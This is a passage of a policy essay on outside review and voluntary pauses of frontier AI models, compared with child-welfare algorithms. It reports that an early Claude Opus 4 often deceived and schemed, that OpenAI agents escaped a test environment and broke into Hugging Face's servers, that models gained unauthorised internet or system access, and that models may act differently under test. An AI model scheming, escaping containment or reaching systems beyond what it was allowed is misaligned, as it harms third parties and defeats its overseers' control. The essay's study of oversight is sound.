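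In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described controls for research, use by the company's own staff, and public release. A model must pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next. Training now takes place without live internet access, and the company can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) also reported.

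Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models under voluntary agreements with developers. In late 2024 the two, under earlier names, jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published their findings. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that both companies faced a voluntary federal review whose details were not public. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that carry out such tests.

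Outside evaluators have traditionally had little time with a model and limited information about how the developer trained it. Anthropic has promised them more, and its chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that evaluators with "employee-like access" have begun working inside the company. They can check whether Anthropic follows its own safety procedures, which testing the finished model can't show.

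The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it does not require approval before release. Most of the largest developers have also signed a code of practice that commits them to using outside evaluators in most cases and sending a report to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, and it can restrict or withdraw a model.

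California's law has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets both laws. Its process applies to models OpenAI has released, but only in some cases to models its own staff use. By September 2026, according to Lehane, California's legislature had also passed bills to designate independent organisations that could assess AI risks and to set standards for AI auditors. The governor had not yet signed them.

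### Changes that reviewers obtained

The best-documented changes followed tests in which outsiders found a specific flaw. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent's and GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI changed its software, filters and policy enforcement in response. The American institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

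These cases meet the standard of proof used for the child-welfare reviews fairly well. OpenAI is unlikely to have planned to fix a flaw it did not know about, so the testers probably caused the repairs. The account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the partnership as a success but also had to admit that its safeguards had failed. Some of the testing continued after launch, so not every repair came before release. All the changes were to safeguards, and none stopped a product.

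According to Anthropic's 2025 report on its model Claude Opus 4, the outside evaluator Apollo Research tested an early version and advised Anthropic not to release it or use it internally, because it deceived and schemed so often. Anthropic trained the model further to reduce the problem before releasing it. But Anthropic's own staff had seen similar behaviour in early versions, so they would probably have tried to correct it without Apollo's advice. Apollo also gave the public an outside description of the problem, which is valuable even if it did not change the model.

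Developers may also have made changes they never published. A company has little reason to announce that a reviewer found something embarrassing, and confidentiality agreements can prevent the reviewer from disclosing it. As with child-welfare tools, the published cases therefore cannot show how often reviews work.

### Pauses that companies chose

Companies themselves chose the largest delays of 2026, and two of those delays followed security failures. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been running the agents with reduced safeguards to measure how dangerous their hacking abilities were.

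In August OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's abilities as the reasons for stronger controls. OpenAI had also asked for outside help. The security firm CrowdStrike helped to review the break-in, and two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the models' behaviour, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

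The outside reviewers do not appear to have caused the August pause. OpenAI announced it on 18 August, and METR published its report later that month. METR may have raised concerns privately before then, and its findings may have shaped later controls. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October. Like the August pause, this one followed an incident, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet.

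Anthropic delayed training its next model without a prior incident. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of Amodei's essay that gives the original start as November and the new one as January.

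Amodei presents the delay as Anthropic's own choice. The embedded evaluators may have influenced the decision, but he does not credit them with it. The original November date comes only from the announcement of the delay, so outsiders cannot compare the new schedule with an earlier published plan.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) is two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is low because Anthropic's researchers keep working while the training run is delayed, so they still make much of the progress they would have made without the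 delay.

Lifland is more hopeful about another of Anthropic's measures. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. The group estimates that if developers followed such a rule throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes requiring by law, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

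All these numbers depend on uncertain forecasts and measure only one benefit of waiting. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of its model, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as before. The right test would be whether security and alignment had reached a stated level by January, since neither a fixed number of weeks nor a new training date shows that a company has met a safety standard. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly argued about OpenAI's August pause that a laboratory should take as long as it needs to meet such a standard.

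Amodei argues that voluntary measures can spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic hires someone who was drawn by one of its safety practices, he asks the new employee to tell the companies they turned down that this was a reason. After a few of these messages, he writes, those companies take more interest in the practice. Visible practices could plausibly spread this way, but companies have less reason to adopt one that recruits never hear about.

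Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so a race to match them would not be enough. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the release or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

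### The OpenAI dismissals and the independence of reviewers

OpenAI chose the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face incident, much as Allegheny County worked with ethics reviewers who belonged to its developers' team. METR is a separate organisation, so it was more independent than those reviewers, but it still needed OpenAI's staff to answer questions and provide records.

That is why the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in early October 2026 matters for outside review. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a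 breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers reject that explanation. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

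In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of a leak to the press. They write that conduct that was normal a month earlier had become grounds for sudden dismissal, and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that the three feared the company might abandon a recent safety commitment. OpenAI denied having abandoned it.

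OpenAI has not published enough about its investigation for outsiders to decide between these accounts. A company may rightly dismiss employees who mishandle secrets, even if they work on safety. But if staff cannot tell what they may share, they are likely to tell an outside evaluator less, whatever the reason for the dismissals. Written rules agreed before an investigation could protect the company's secrets and the employees who answer the evaluator's questions.

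International commitments leave developers similar discretion. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company could therefore decide that an outside test was not appropriate for a particular model and still keep its promise on testing.

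### How frontier models differ from child-welfare tools

Allegheny's hotline tool helps with one decision, whether to investigate a report, so a reviewer can list who sees the score and what they may do with it. But people use a frontier model to write software, ask about symptoms, run a business or attack a computer network, and each use may need different safeguards. A reviewer of such a model has to choose a few dangers to test and may miss a serious one.

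Allegheny's developers could look up what happened to each child within two years, but the worst harms that developers fear from a frontier model, such as a biological attack, are rare or have never happened. Developers therefore have no base rate for estimating how many to expect.

Even many clean tests would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose testers give a model 10,000 independent tasks and none leads to serious harm. A standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 3 divided by the number of tests, with 95% confidence. Here that is 3 in 10,000, so a million similar uses could still produce 300 cases of serious harm. Testers would need about three million clean results to lower the limit to one case per million uses. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but a frontier model, unlike a fixed scoring formula, may behave differently in tests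 than in ordinary use.

Developers therefore measure abilities that could lead to harm, such as finding flaws in software. These abilities are proxies for harm, like foster placement in a child-welfare model, but developers have no equivalent of hospital records to check them against. Researchers have few ways to check whether a model that scores well on a test of dangerous biological knowledge would help a real attacker.

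Dare defended child-welfare models by comparing their mistakes with those of the social workers who already made the decisions. A frontier model often does not replace any single existing practice, but testers can make narrower comparisons. They can give one group of volunteers a model and another group only internet search, then see which gets further with a harmless version of a dangerous task. They can also compare a new model with the one it will replace. Neither comparison shows how much harm society should accept from a model that can do things no earlier system could.

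The people at risk from a frontier model are also harder to identify. Allegheny could ask parents about Hello Baby and let them opt out, although it gave them little power over the program. A frontier model can harm people who have never used it and whom its developer could not have consulted. OpenAI's test led to a break-in on the servers of Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part.

That incident also means that a review just before release may come too late. Testing a child-welfare model on old records cannot send an investigator to anyone's home, so the agency knows when the model will start to affect real cases. A frontier model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. Axios reported that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to systems during tests, after staff accidentally gave them an internet connection. OpenAI's plan to require safety documents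 during training addresses this problem better than a single check before launch would.

Companies also face more pressure to proceed than most public agencies do, because a company that waits may lose customers and staff to a competitor. Oregon could replace its hotline tool with a checklist without that risk. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's August effort looked genuine, but said whether it lasted would depend on market pressure and how hard alignment is to verify.

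### Whether the comparison is useful

These differences support an argument that we can learn little about frontier AI from child welfare. The English and Japanese trials needed past cases, and Colorado's needed families that researchers could assign at random. Nobody can run a similar experiment on a catastrophe. OpenAI also has doubts about matching the safety cases of aviation and nuclear power, which suggests that even comparisons with other dangerous technologies have limits.

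The argument is right about the statistics. A pass mark like England's 65% would mean little for a harm that has never occurred, and a good record in narrow tests cannot show that a general-purpose model is safe. But many failures in the child-welfare cases had other causes. New Zealand's ministry got approval for one plan and then proposed another. Allegheny's ethics reviewers reported after the county had signed the contract, and Amsterdam let benefit recipients criticise its model but not stop it. A frontier developer can make the same mistakes whether or not anyone can measure the risk precisely, for example by showing evaluators an early version and releasing a later one, or by asking for advice after announcing a launch date.

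The comparison is weaker on who should have the power to refuse. An elected minister stopped New Zealand's study, and an alderman stopped Amsterdam's model. Both answered to voters, and neither had built the system. The managers who decide on a frontier release answer to a board and investors. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block releases, but expects disputed judgements because the science of risk assessment is still poor.

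For that reason, Lifland would rely less on reviews of individual models. He would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research than block a model when its safeguards are inadequate for its abilities. A regulator could enforce a cap without deciding whether a particular model was safe, though it would still have to choose the limit and find out how much computing power each company used.
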